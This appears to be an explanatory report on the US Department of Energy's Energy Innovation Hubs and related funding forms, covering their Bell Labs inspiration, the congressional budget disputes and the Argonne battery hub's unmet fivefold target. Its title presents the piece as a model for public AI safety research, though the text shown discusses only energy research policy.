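# Energy Innovation Hubs and Energy Frontier Research Centers: large research centres as a model for public AI safety research

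## Four ways the US Department of Energy funds research teams

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) is the federal department responsible for nuclear warheads, the cleanup of old weapons sites and most civilian energy research. It is also the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences. Between 2007 and 2010, it began funding research teams in four new ways. These differ most clearly in how much money a team gets and for how long. Bioenergy Research Centers and Energy Innovation Hubs were to receive about $25 million a year each, while Energy Frontier Research Centers got a few million dollars a year. A new agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), funded short projects that typically cost a few million dollars in total.

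### The department and its laboratories

Congress created DOE in 1977 in response to that decade's energy crisis, but the department's origins lie in the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. It still spends the largest share of its money on weapons. Of the $49.1 billion that DOE received for fiscal year 2026, about $25.4 billion went to nuclear security and $8.6 billion to cleanup, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The Office of Science received $8.25 billion.

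The Office of Science funds most of DOE's basic research into how materials, molecules, organisms and particles behave. One of its programs, Basic Energy Sciences (BES), covers the chemistry and materials science behind new energy technologies. BES had $2.68 billion in 2026, and it runs the Energy Frontier Research Centers and some of the hubs. Another program, Biological and Environmental Research, runs the bioenergy centres.

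DOE's applied offices start from a technology and try to bring it into use. For example, the Office of Nuclear Energy works on reactors and their fuel. For most of the period since 2007, an Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy did the same for solar and wind power, buildings and manufacturing. In November 2025 DOE folded it into a new Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026), which is why current budgets use a different name from the one found in the history of the hubs.

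Much of the research happens at DOE's 17 national laboratories. These are standing institutions that the government owns and, in all but one case, a contractor runs. Princeton University operates the plasma physics laboratory at Princeton, for example, and UT-Battelle, a company, operates Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself (National Laboratory Directors' Council, 2021). The use of contractors dates from the Second World War. Its main attraction is flexibility, because many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors (Gallo, 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). Operating contracts run for up to five years at a time, but DOE can renew them after a review, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964.

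The kind of research centre that DOE began funding in 2007 is much less permanent than a national laboratory. It is an award for a set number of years to a team from several universities, laboratories and companies. A national laboratory often leads the team or supplies part of it, and continues to exist after the award ends.

### How the money reaches a centre

DOE gets its money from Congress, most of it one year at a time. The federal fiscal year begins on October 1 and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends. Months before it begins, the President sends Congress a nonbinding budget request. The House and Senate appropriations committees then each write an Energy and Water Development bill (about 80% of the money in it goes to DOE), along with a report in which the committee tells the department how to spend particular sums. The two chambers negotiate a common text, pass it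 and send it to the President to sign. If they have not finished by October 1, they usually pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running.

Budget proposals for the same agency can differ widely, as they did for ARPA-E for 2026. ARPA-E had $460 million in 2025. For 2026, the administration asked for $200 million, the House bill offered $350 million and the Senate bill $414 million, according to a comparison by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The final law gave ARPA-E $350 million. The President signed it on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

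The 2027 budget is running late as well. The request went to Congress on April 3, 2026, and would cut BES by about a fifth, to $2.15 billion. The House committee proposed $2.78 billion. *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills* (Picon, 2026) reported preparations for the floor debate in late June, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text only on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year had begun. A continuing resolution expires on December 11, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the funding levels in November as still unsettled. The gap between the request and the House figure is $633 million, or the yearly cost of some 25 hubs at the original rate.

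A five-year award does not guarantee five years of money, because DOE agrees a budget with the team for the whole term but has to fund each year's instalment from that year's appropriation. DOE first asked for hubs in its 2010 budget request, which sought $35 million for each of eight hubs in the first year and planned for $25 million each in every later year. The American Institute of Physics's *Uncertain Outlook for DOE’s Energy Innovation Hubs* (2009) records that House appropriators calculated this could come to more than $2 billion over ten years. The request before Congress that year was for $280 million, and the rest would depend on later votes.

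Congress can also cut funding for a single centre. In 2014 it used an appropriations law to scale back the hub for energy-efficient buildings partway through its first term, according to *Task Force Report to Support the Evaluation of New Funding Constructs* (2014), which the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board published. ARPA-E's existing projects are partly protected from such cuts because the agency commits the full cost of a project when it makes the award. A smaller appropriation therefore mainly reduces the number of new projects it can start.

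### The four forms compared

The table gives basic facts about all four forms, collected by the same advisory board, which advises the Secretary of Energy. The figures describe the original design and the situation in early 2014, and DOE has since changed many of the amounts and some of the rules.

| | Bioenergy Research Center | Energy Frontier Research Center | ARPA-E project | Energy Innovation Hub |
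|---|---|---|---|---|
| First funded | 2007 | 2009 | 2009 | 2010 |
| Number | 3 | 46 in the first round | 362 by February 2014 | 3, then 5 |
| Money per award | $10 million at the start, then $25 million a year | $2 million to $4.5 million a year | $1 million to $10 million in total, about $3 million on average | $25 million a year |
| Length | Five years after the initial award | Five years | Usually three to four years | Five years, with a possible second five |
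| Who leads | A national laboratory or a university | A university, national laboratory, nonprofit or company | Most often a small company or a university, with an ARPA-E program director overseeing the work | A national laboratory or a university, at the head of a consortium |
| Kind of work | Basic biology of plants and microbes, up to the point where applied research can take over | Fundamental science that an energy technology needs | High-risk technology development | Basic science through to a prototype, or to a risk that industry will accept |
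| How it ends | Outside review before renewal; a second term to 2017, with no public plan beyond it | The term expires, and the centre may compete with newcomers for another | The term expires without renewal, or ARPA-E cancels the project early for missing its milestones | Review towards the end of the first term, leading to full renewal, partial renewal or a phased close |

Energy research is often pictured as a line. It starts with basic research, where scientists try to understand, say, why a battery electrode degrades. Applied researchers then use that understanding to make a better electrode. Next, a working prototype battery is built and tested, and the last stage is manufacture and sale. Real projects move back and forth along this line, but it is a fair guide to what DOE wanted from each form of funding.

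Energy Frontier Research Centers (EFRCs) do basic research. DOE held 12 workshops over five years, with about 1,500 participants, to list the scientific questions that held energy technologies back, and then invited teams to propose work on any of them. DOE expects published knowledge in return. An EFRC is larger than an ordinary research grant, and its director can move money from one investigator to another as results come in.

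The three Bioenergy Research Centers (BRCs) also start with basic science, but on the narrower subject of turning plant matter into fuels and other products. DOE said in its management plan that it would judge them above all on bringing the basic science "to a point that can easily transition to applied science". It treats the three as a single program with common goals.

ARPA-E funds research closer to the prototype stage. Congress authorized the agency in 2007, modeling it on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and first funded it in the 2009 economic stimulus law. It looks for technologies that could have a large impact but that private investors still find too risky. Its program directors, who serve limited terms, pick a problem and fund competing approaches to it, expecting many to fail.

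The hubs were meant to cover more of the range from basic science to technology than any of the others. Steven Chu, then Secretary of Energy, proposed them partly on the model of Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm. In a single hub, chemists, engineers and companies would work on one problem under one management, and researchers would return to the basic science when a prototype ran into difficulties. A DOE official compared the hubs with the EFRCs in a 2009 document that AIP reproduced. EFRC applicants chose from a long list of topics, while the Secretary personally picked the hub topics as the most critical. DOE would renew an EFRC for its scientific progress, but a hub had to show an effect on technology as well. Ideally, a hub would also have a central location, because DOE thought the hub's intellectual leaders needed to be in the same place.

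In practice, how far a hub took its research depended on which office funded it. The Department of Energy's page about the hubs says that those under the Office of Science carry early-stage research as far as research prototypes, while those under the applied offices continue to the point of commercialization. Comparing hubs' results directly is therefore risky, because their jobs differ.

### The five original hubs

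Congress paid for three hubs in the 2010 budget and two more in the 2012 budget:

- Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis: California Institute of Technology and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory; BES; making fuel directly from sunlight.
- Energy Efficient Building Systems Design Hub: Pennsylvania State University; Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy; designing buildings that use less energy.
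- Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors: Oak Ridge National Laboratory; Office of Nuclear Energy; improving nuclear reactors through computer modelling.
- Joint Center for Energy Storage Research: Argonne National Laboratory; BES; batteries for vehicles and the power grid that go beyond lithium-ion.
- Critical Materials Institute: Ames Laboratory; Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy; securing rare earths and other materials that energy technologies need.

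Later lists of five differ, because the buildings hub dropped out and DOE added one for desalination.

### One centre or many teams

DOE argued for the hubs on the grounds that some problems had proved "the most resistant to solution by usual R&D enterprise structures", in the words of a July 2009 document quoted by AIP. House appropriators were not sure that the department needed another structure. When DOE requested a battery hub, they noted that more than ten of the new EFRCs already planned to work wholly or largely on energy storage.

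The objection is a good one because the sums are similar. A hub costs $25 million a year, and ten EFRCs, at $2 million to $5 million each, cost $20 million to $50 million a year. Over five years a hub costs $125 million, which would also pay for about forty average ARPA-E projects. So when DOE funds a hub, it gives up many separate attempts by people who might have disagreed with the hub's director about what was worth trying.

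DOE hopes to get coordination in exchange. Ten independent teams may each improve one part of a battery without anyone being responsible for whether the parts work together. A hub's director can see that the new electrolyte ruins the new electrode and move people and money to fix the problem. The team can also share equipment that no small group could afford. But if DOE has chosen the wrong target or director, all the money is in the wrong place, and the people who might have exposed the mistake are working elsewhere or not at all. The bioenergy program is a compromise between the two approaches, with three large centres working on one broad problem.

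Whether concentrating money in one managed centre works better than spreading it over many teams presumably depends on the problem, particularly on whether its parts have to fit together and whether anyone knows enough at the start to set a sensible target. The battery hub is a useful example because it had an unusually precise target and DOE was funding smaller teams to work on storage at the same time.

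## How the hubs were modelled on Bell Labs and cut back by Congress

Steven Chu worked at Bell Laboratories for nine years, according to Science News' *DOE wants to become more like Bell Labs*, and won a Nobel Prize for physics research he did there. In March 2009, as Secretary of Energy, he told a Senate committee that he wanted DOE to become "the modern version of the old Bell Labs" (Chu 2009, *Statement of Steven Chu*). The hubs were his most direct attempt to do this. He asked Congress for eight and got three, each with less money than he had wanted.

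### What Chu took from Bell Labs

Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system until its breakup in 1984. At Bell Labs, physicists who studied how electrons move through crystals worked alongside engineers who designed telephone equipment. Eric Isaacs, who spent 15 years there before becoming director of Argonne National Laboratory, said that Bell "had the full value chain" of basic science, applied science and engineering. He had an interest in the matter, as Physics Today's *Congress rejects most of Chu’s energy ‘Bell Lab-lets’* (2009) reported that he was trying to win the battery hub for Argonne.

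Chu also admired how quickly the managers made decisions. They were leading researchers themselves, and they talked an idea over with the person who had it. In a talk at MIT, described in MIT Technology Review's *DOE Energy Hubs on the Brink* (2009), Chu said they could reject an idea within an hour and approve one "within a day or a week". After one or two conversations, a scientist with a new idea would probably be sitting with a world expert who knew what others had tried and where they had gone wrong.

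Admirers of Bell Labs emphasize above all the freedom its managers gave scientists to pursue basic research for years, often with no product in view. Chu wanted hub scientists to have the same freedom. In a talk at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, he showed a slide of the young researchers he had worked with at Bell Labs in the late 1970s. He said two-thirds of them later entered the National Academy of Sciences and five won Nobel Prizes (Xconomy, *Hire Brash Young Turks to Create the New Bell Labs*). This record is impressive, but it is hard to tell how much of it was due to the management and how much to AT&T's ability to hire the best young physicists in the country.

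Chu's example for the senators was the transistor. In the 1920s and 1930s, he said, Bell Labs concentrated on making vacuum tubes last longer, while a much smaller program looked into a completely different device based on quantum physics. The small program led to the transistor, which AT&T wanted because it needed a better way to amplify speech on its telephone lines (Inside Climate News' *Chu* (2009)).

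### What DOE added from the wartime laboratories

DOE's official descriptions of the hubs gave as much space to the Second World War as to Bell Labs. The wartime models were the Manhattan Project's laboratories at Los Alamos and Chicago, and MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar. (DOE sometimes misidentified the radar laboratory as Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT didn't set up until 1951.) DOE's *What are the Energy Innovation Hubs?* (2010) praised the wartime laboratories for their "forceful centralized scientific management". Each had worked on one challenge under scientists who ran the project from day to day.

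A hub director was to have similar powers. Under the plan DOE issued in July 2009, reproduced in AIP's *Administration Highlights Proposed DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2009), the director and a small leadership team would follow the research daily and move people and money as soon as results called for it. DOE wanted "a fierce sense of urgency to deliver solutions".

It is hard to give scientists the freedom that Chu remembered, to explore for years without a product in mind, if a director can reassign them next month because the electrolyte team is behind. Chu himself leaned different ways at different times. In August 2009 he told the President's science advisers, "It’s not about writing research papers anymore", and said that researchers had to "deliver the goods" (APS News' *Chu Lays Out Ambitious Plan for Energy Research*). A month later he was praising the freedom at Bell Labs.

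DOE could partly reconcile the two by having the Secretary choose the topic and letting the people in the hub decide how to attack it without asking Washington. But this mostly gives freedom to the director, who then decides how much of it individual scientists get. That may matter because, according to Chu, the transistor came from a side program while the main effort went into improving vacuum tubes. A director under pressure to meet a five-year goal would have good reason to close such a program and move its staff to the main effort.

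### Where the comparison fails

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and regulators let it recover its costs, including much of its research, through telephone rates. Bell Labs could therefore count on an income from year to year. Chu knew this was unusual. He told the science advisers that when an ordinary company starts a four- or five-year research program, stock analysts object, the share price falls and the board gives in. He was arguing for public support of research, but the hubs were funded by annual appropriations, which are not very steady either.

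A hub also had less time than Bell Labs. With a renewal it would last ten years, and DOE would grant a third term only "in extremely rare instances". If Chu's dates are right, the program that produced the transistor began in the 1930s at the latest, and Inside Climate News dates the first demonstration to 1948. So the work took at least about a decade, as long as a renewed hub would last, and AT&T's laboratory device still needed years of engineering after that.

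Unlike the hubs, Bell Labs and the Manhattan Project had ready customers for their work. AT&T owned the telephone lines that needed better amplifiers, and it could install whatever its laboratory developed. The US Army was an even more willing customer for the Manhattan Project, and price was not a concern. DOE does not buy car batteries or sell fuel, so a hub had to interest private companies in its inventions, and those inventions had to compete with gasoline and other cheap products that already worked.

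Three policy scholars at Harvard saw this gap in DOE's wider plans, though they were not writing about Bell Labs. In *DOE FY 2010 Budget Request and Recovery Act Funding for Energy Research*, Anadon, Gallagher and Bunn (2009) welcomed the hubs, the EFRCs and ARPA-E. They thought hubs could bring disciplines together and connect basic with applied research "if designed properly". But they wanted the government to begin with prices, including a substantial price on carbon emissions, to create demand for the new technologies. A carbon price, which Congress never enacted, would have given the hubs some of the demand that AT&T gave Bell Labs.

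Two critics at MIT doubted that anyone could copy Bell Labs. Howard Anderson, a venture capitalist who taught at the business school, told MIT Technology Review that many people had tried to build a small Bell Labs and that it "has never quite succeeded". He said that in the laboratory's best years, no venture capital firms were offering $5 million to anyone on a government salary who made a breakthrough. William Aulet, who directed MIT's entrepreneurship centre, thought that industry had moved away from that model. Companies such as Cisco drew on outside researchers and allowed technologies to be spun out into new businesses, and he expected a hub that worked this way to do better than one that tried to do everything itself.

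Neither critic offered a systematic comparison, and Chu also relied largely on his own experience. Still, a hub could copy the parts of Bell Labs that he described most concretely, such as quick decisions by people who understand the science, because they do not require a monopoly. The comparison with Bell Labs gives much less reason to expect results like the transistor, which probably owed a lot to AT&T's money, patience and telephone network.

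### The 2009 request

In May 2009, the administration sent Congress its detailed budget for fiscal year 2010. It requested $35 million for each hub, including $10 million to renovate space and buy equipment. Four applied offices and the Office of Science would share the hubs. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that Chu wanted to spread the hubs across these offices to change the culture of the whole laboratory system.

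The House and Senate appropriations committees reported their bills in early July. The House committee offered $35 million for a single hub and let Chu choose which of the eight it would be. The Senate committee decided on each topic separately. The table shows its decisions and the final outcome, based on AIP's accounts of the bills.

| Proposed hub | Office that would run it | Senate committee, July 2009 | Final law, October 2009 |
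|---|---|---|---|
| Fuels from sunlight | Office of Science | $22 million, if DOE could free the money | $22 million |
| Energy-efficient building design | Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy | $22 million, if DOE could free the money | $22 million |
| Modelling and simulation of nuclear reactors | Nuclear Energy | Supported | $22 million |
| Batteries and energy storage | Office of Science | No comment | Nothing |
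| Solar electricity | Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy | Refused | Nothing |
| Materials, devices and systems for the power grid | Electricity Delivery and Energy Reliability | Refused | Nothing |
| Carbon capture and storage | Fossil Energy | Refused | Nothing |
| Extreme materials (for the insides of advanced reactors) | Nuclear Energy | Refused | Nothing |

The Senate committee gave a reason for only some of its refusals. It turned down the extreme materials hub, for instance, because DOE had just ended an upgrade at Los Alamos that the committee considered the best opportunity for such research.

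### The appropriators' objections

The House committee called the hubs "a promising concept" but had two complaints, which AIP quoted. One was redundancy, because DOE had started three other programs in less than two years. The committee accepted that these differed from the hubs in size, in details and in how basic the research was, but it thought the approaches were similar and the topics overlapped. Its main example was batteries, which the EFRCs were already working on. It wrote that another set of centres risked "adding confusion and redundancy".

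DOE was paying for the EFRCs and ARPA-E mostly with one-time money from the economic stimulus. The 2010 request already included another $100 million to continue and expand the EFRCs. Members of Congress who agreed to eight hubs could expect to have to fund the hubs, the EFRCs and ARPA-E together once the stimulus ran out.

The committee's other complaint was about planning, because the DOE offices that were to run the hubs had given inconsistent answers about how they would choose sites, hire staff and measure progress. The offices also disagreed on whether a hub would be a place or a network of researchers who stayed where they were. The committee wanted a report on these matters within 60 days of the law's enactment and another by April 2010, and said it would reconsider further hubs after seeing how the first one did. Representative Ed Pastor, who managed the bill on the House floor,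 called the hubs "a work in progress".

### DOE's reply

DOE answered on July 22 with a nine-page document, including six pages of questions and answers, that addressed much of the complaint about planning. Each hub would be in one building, though outside collaborators could take part, and would get at most $135 million over its first five years. DOE staff and outside experts would review its progress, and an oversight board would decide whether to renew it. On July 27, the White House budget office said that the administration "strongly opposes" the cuts.

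But DOE's July list of topics also illustrated the committee's point. It had "nuclear fuel management" where the budget had "extreme materials", and Congress would have had to guess whether these were the same hub. They may have been, since the money for extreme materials was to come from the nuclear fuel program.

On redundancy, the department said its programs differed. ARPA-E, for example, would not fund discovery science, while a hub would have one team take a problem from fundamental research to something industry could use.

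This is a fair answer for ARPA-E. It works less well for batteries, because the House committee had already accepted that the programs differed in form and was objecting that their topics overlapped. DOE's best response on batteries was its promise of better coordination, but no hub existed in 2009 to test that promise.

Chu partly blamed himself, telling the science advisers in August that he had struggled to persuade the House and should have appealed to its members in person.

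### Three hubs at $22 million

House and Senate negotiators agreed to fund three hubs at $22 million each. The $66 million total was less than a quarter of the $280 million that DOE had requested. Pastor described this to the House on October 1 as "a prudent level of funding" that would diversify DOE's energy research (Congressional Record (2009)). The President signed the bill on October 28. Congress was generally reluctant to fund new programs that year, and ARPA-E received none of the $10 million requested (AIP, *FY 2010 DOE Office of Science Appropriations Bill* (2009)).

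The $22 million for each hub probably had little to do with what a hub needs. The renewable energy office had requested $44 million for facilities at South Table Mountain, a laboratory site in Colorado, but the stimulus paid for them. The Senate committee suggested using the $44 million for two hubs instead, and the Department of Energy split it equally between solar fuels and buildings, according to a footnote in its *FY2012 EERE Congressional Budget Request*. The reactor hub then got $22 million too.

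DOE kept its plan of $25 million for each later year, so a hub could now receive up to $122 million over five years instead of $135 million. The whole cut came in the first year, when each hub still had to pay for its renovations and equipment. A hub that spent the full $10 million DOE allowed for these had $12 million left for research that year, about half of what Chu had planned.

In its 2012 budget, the administration proposed to double the number of hubs to six by adding batteries, the power grid and critical materials, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of Energy*. Batteries and the grid were among the five rejected topics from the 2009 list. Critical materials, which are important and at risk of running short, such as rare earths, were a new topic. They are different from the subject of the rejected hub for extreme materials, where "extreme" referred to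 the heat and radiation inside a reactor.

Congress agreed to hubs for batteries and critical materials but again left out the grid. It provided $20 million to start the battery hub. More than two years after the House committee first complained about planning, Congress also told DOE to report within 120 days on what every hub should achieve in each of its five years and what it must do to be considered for a second term (AIP's *FY 2012 Appropriation for Department of Energy* (2011)).

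## The battery hub and its target of five times the energy at one-fifth the cost

The battery hub that Congress refused to fund in 2009 opened in late 2012 at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, as the Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR). Its members were five national laboratories, five universities and a few outside partners, including Dow and Johnson Controls. DOE offered it up to $120 million over five years. JCESR promised to find, within those five years, technologies that would store at least five times as much energy as the batteries of the day at one-fifth the cost. This target is usually called 5-5-5.

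JCESR gave up the target in 2018 without reaching it. The hub closed in 2023 after spending, by its own account, $240 million over ten years. By then the ordinary lithium-ion battery, which the hub had refused to work on because it was improving too slowly, cost less than a fifth of what it had in 2012.

### What the target required

The factor of five came from comparing batteries with gasoline and natural gas. George Crabtree, a physicist, directed JCESR from its start until his death in January 2023. In his talk *Addressing Climate Change with Next-Generation Energy Storage Research* (Crabtree, 2015), he compared the 63-mile range of a Nissan Leaf with the 400 miles a Honda Accord could drive on one tank. Five times the energy would raise a car battery from 16 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to 80 kWh. For the grid, he put the cost of backing up a wind farm with batteries at five times the cost of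 using a gas plant. Such comparisons are a sensible way to work out how good a battery has to be before people will buy it, but they don't show whether chemists can make one in five years.

Crabtree's slides also turned the slogan into two specifications:

| | Vehicle battery | Grid battery |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 per kWh | $100 per kWh |
| Energy | 400 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg) and 400 per litre | – |
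| Power | 800 watts per kilogram and 800 per litre | – |
| Round-trip efficiency | – | 95% |
| Cycle life | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Calendar life | 15 years | 20 years |

A cycle is one charge and discharge, so a grid battery that completed one cycle a day would reach 7,000 cycles in about 19 years. Round-trip efficiency is the share of the electricity put into a battery that comes out again. The grid specification has no figure for energy by weight, presumably because grid batteries stay in one place. The target of five times the energy therefore had little to do with the grid market.

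*Energy storage emerging* (Trahey, Brushett and colleagues, 2020), a paper by JCESR's scientists, repeats two of these figures. It gives the goals as 400 Wh/kg and $100 per kWh for a complete battery pack, including the casing and wiring as well as the cells. It describes each as a fivefold improvement, which implies a starting point of 80 Wh/kg and $500 per kWh. Meeting both goals would cut the weight of an 80 kWh car battery from a tonne to 200 kilograms and its cost from $40,000 to $8,000.

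The starting price is uncertain. *JCESR Scientific Progress and Technological Impact* (Crabtree, 2022) put the 2012 price of a grid battery at $825 per kWh, one-fifth of which is $165. So "one-fifth the cost" and "$100 per kWh" could be quite different goals, depending on the starting price.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Industrial Consortia Initiative Case Study* (2015), which JCESR's managers wrote at the department's request, JCESR would deliver two prototypes, one for cars and one for the grid, rather than full-sized packs. The prototypes had to be "capable of delivering" the fivefold gains once a manufacturer scaled them up. Judging whether a small laboratory cell had met the target would therefore depend on a calculation about a hypothetical factory.

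### How a price became a list of materials

The target's largest effect was to exclude lithium-ion batteries from the hub's research. Crabtree's 2015 conference paper, *The Joint Center for Energy Storage Research*, reported that their performance was improving by 8% a year and their cost falling by 5% a year. At those rates, a fivefold gain in performance takes about 21 years and a fivefold cut in cost about 31. Crabtree concluded that JCESR had to work only on batteries "beyond lithium-ion".

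JCESR counted at least 18 possible battery designs and between 50 and 100 combinations of design and materials. Each combination needed two new electrodes and a new electrolyte (the substance between them that charged atoms travel through), and all three had to work together. Crabtree argued that this task could not be divided among small groups, and DOE made the same argument for hubs in general.

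JCESR started to narrow the choice with cost models, which estimate the price and weight of a complete battery before anyone builds it. The modellers also worked backwards from the targets for the pack to find the lowest voltage and charge capacity that a new material could have and still be useful.

Rough arithmetic shows why this ruled out so many materials. The energy that a cathode (the positive electrode) stores per kilogram is its voltage multiplied by its charge capacity per kilogram. Crabtree reported that many good candidates for magnesium and calcium batteries worked at 2.5 to 4 volts and held 100 to 200 ampere-hours per kilogram, which gives 250 to 800 Wh/kg. A 250 Wh/kg cathode could not make a 400 Wh/kg pack even if everything else in the pack weighed nothing. With an 800 Wh/kg cathode, the rest of the pack can weigh no more than the cathode.

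Modelling also changed the hub's view of lithium-oxygen batteries, which take in oxygen from the air. Their energy density is very high if one counts only the lithium and the oxygen, but a real battery would also need equipment to remove water and carbon dioxide from the air, or tanks and pumps for pure oxygen. Including this equipment cut the estimated energy density by as much as a factor of ten. Argonne National Laboratory's *JCESR accomplishments halfway through its five-year charter* reported that JCESR moved its effort to lithium-sulfur batteries.

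The next step was to test materials on a computer. JCESR's researchers simulated about 1,800 pairings of a charged atom with a cathode material. They first calculated properties that were quick to compute, such as voltage and stability. For the pairings that passed, they then ran the slower calculation of how easily the atom moves. About 30 pairings were worth further study. For electrolytes, they built a database called the Electrolyte Genome, and by the middle of 2015 they had calculated key properties of more than 16,000 organic molecules. Battery developers had been using only a few dozen of the many thousands of possible electrolyte recipes, and the computer search covered far more than anyone could have tested in a laboratory.

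Laboratory work then revealed effects the simulations had missed. For example, experiments at Argonne showed that just over five parts per million of water changes how lithium reacts with oxygen. Real batteries always contain several times that much water, and their makers usually don't know the amount.

Near the end of its second year, JCESR chose four prototype directions and organized the work on them into "sprints". In each sprint, a small team had one to six months to answer a single question, such as whether magnesium will enter a manganese oxide cathode. The answer could end a prototype, lead to the next question or send the problem back to the scientists doing exploratory work. The managers kept some exploratory work going throughout because they expected promising batteries to fail for unforeseen reasons.

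### What blocked each kind of battery

In a lithium-ion battery, lithium atoms that have each lost one electron move back and forth between two solid electrodes, fitting into gaps in the electrodes' structure. A multivalent battery replaces lithium with a metal such as magnesium, whose atoms each lose two electrons and so carry twice the charge.

The extra charge also causes the main difficulties. It pulls on the surrounding material, and standard lithium-ion cathodes do not work with such atoms. Before JCESR, researchers had demonstrated only one working magnesium system, in 2000, and many thought magnesium would always move too slowly through a solid. JCESR's simulations and measurements showed that it can move quickly if the gaps in the solid have the right shape. But the hub found a new problem in the electrolyte. Magnesium regains its two electrons one at a time, and after regaining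 the first it is reactive enough to break down electrolyte molecules. JCESR demonstrated long-lasting laboratory cells using magnesium, calcium and zinc, but a high-energy cathode was still missing.

Lithium-sulfur batteries store energy in chemical bonds between lithium and sulfur. Sulfur is cheap and abundant, but the compounds that form halfway through the reaction dissolve in the electrolyte, drift to the other electrode and discharge the battery. Side reactions also use up the electrolyte. Developers usually compensate by adding more electrolyte, which makes the battery last longer but also makes it heavier and more expensive, moving it away from the target. JCESR instead used an electrolyte in which these compounds barely dissolve. Metal needles also grow on the lithium metal electrode and can short-circuit the cell. Argonne reported an electrolyte that suppressed them for thousands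 of cycles.

A flow battery stores its energy in tanks of liquid and pumps the liquid past electrodes, so adding capacity mostly means buying bigger tanks. Existing versions dissolve metals such as vanadium in water, which limits the voltage. JCESR tried organic liquids instead and built energy-storing molecules large enough for a cheap porous membrane to keep them on their own side of the battery. It was hard to find a single molecule that dissolved well, lasted for years and gave a high voltage. In 2022, Crabtree still described this as the challenge for the field.

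The battery that came closest to market was from a separate effort. It combined sulfur, water and air, was very cheap and could discharge for days, though it was not meant for cars. Form Energy, one of three start-ups from the hub, took it up in 2017, but by 2022 Crabtree was showing the company's iron-air battery instead.

### What JCESR says it achieved

JCESR's *Annual Update* (2019) reported that the hub made four prototypes in its first term, two for cars and two for the grid, after promising two. Energy density tripled in tests, short of the promised fivefold increase. If the starting point was 80 Wh/kg, that would be 240 Wh/kg. JCESR came "within 20 percent" of its cost goal, which would mean about $120 per kWh if the goal was $100.

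These are respectable results for five years' work, but they are hard to interpret. The update does not specify whether the prototype with the best energy density was also the one that came close to the cost target. A battery that achieves only one is much less useful, and the target was difficult mainly because it required both. The cost figure must be a projection, as nobody was manufacturing these batteries. The update gives no results for cycle life, calendar life or efficiency, which were all in the specifications. By 2022, Crabtree was calling the four prototypes "laboratory demonstrations", which is probably a better description.

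All of this comes from JCESR's own account, and no outside laboratory appears to have published tests of the prototypes. DOE gave the hub a Secretary of Energy's Achievement Award in 2018, but DOE also funded the hub.

The scientific output is easier to check. JCESR counted 380 papers in its first term and more than 1,000 by the end, along with 66 inventions and more than 350 alumni. It also said that its research had attracted over $900 million in later funding, including more than $55 million from DOE's applied offices and industry. The hub had promised a library of fundamental knowledge about batteries as well as the prototypes, and it seems to have produced the library.

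JCESR also restated its old goals in softer terms. Its later summary of the first term describes the aim as prototypes that "significantly reduce cost/kWh and increase energy density", a standard by which a threefold gain is a success.

### Lithium-ion and the cost goal

Meanwhile, lithium-ion batteries became cheaper much faster than JCESR had expected. The table combines Crabtree's figures for 2012, 2018 and 2021 with other reports of average pack prices. The 2019 price is from Trahey and colleagues, and the 2023 and 2024 prices are from Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). The 2025 price is from the energy research firm BloombergNEF's annual survey, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). The latest price is from Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (December 1, 2026). The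 prices are not all in the same year's dollars, so the ratios are approximate.

| Year | Lithium-ion price per kWh | 2012 price divided by this price |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $825 | 1.0 |
| 2018 | $181 | 4.6 |
| 2019 | $156 | 5.3 |
| 2021 | $137 | 6.0 |
| 2023 | $139 | 5.9 |
| 2024 | $115 | 7.2 |
| 2025 | $108 | 7.6 |
| 2026 | $117 | 7.1 |

Between 2012 and 2018, the price fell by about 22% a year, not 5%. Lithium-ion batteries had fallen to nearly one-fifth of their 2012 price when JCESR's first term ended, and they fell below that level a year later. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Vehicle Battery Pack Costs for a Light-Duty Vehicle in 2023* (2024) also estimated a price of $139 per kWh for 2023, for packs in large-scale production, and a 90% fall since 2008.

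The fixed goal of $100 per kWh took longer. The average pack has never quite reached it, but packs for electric cars cost less than $100 in 2024 and 2025 before rising to $104 in 2026. Packs for grid storage cost $70 in 2025 and $89 in 2026. If JCESR meant 2012 dollars, the goal is now roughly $140 after inflation, and the average pack has cost less than that since 2024. In 2026 the average pack cost $88 in China but $145 in North America, where tariffs and more local production had raised prices by 16% in a year. DOE had hoped American companies would make the batteries, and by that narrower standard the cost goal is only now within reach.

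Manufacturers did this without any of JCESR's chemistries. Trahey and colleagues credit steady, small improvements in materials and a long period of learning in factories, funded by growing demand. BloombergNEF also cites fierce competition, too many Chinese factories and a shift to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper kind of lithium-ion battery. Some of the recent fall in prices may therefore reflect thin profits more than low costs, and prices that depend on overcapacity can rise again, as they did in 2026.

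Lithium iron phosphate stores less energy per kilogram than the nickel-based cells it often replaces, so buyers have been giving up some energy density to save money. USABC, a battery consortium of American carmakers, has a goal of 300 Wh/kg for a single cell at the end of its life, whereas JCESR wanted 400 Wh/kg from a whole pack. Carmakers turned out to need much less than a fivefold gain, because once batteries were cheap they could put more of them in each car.

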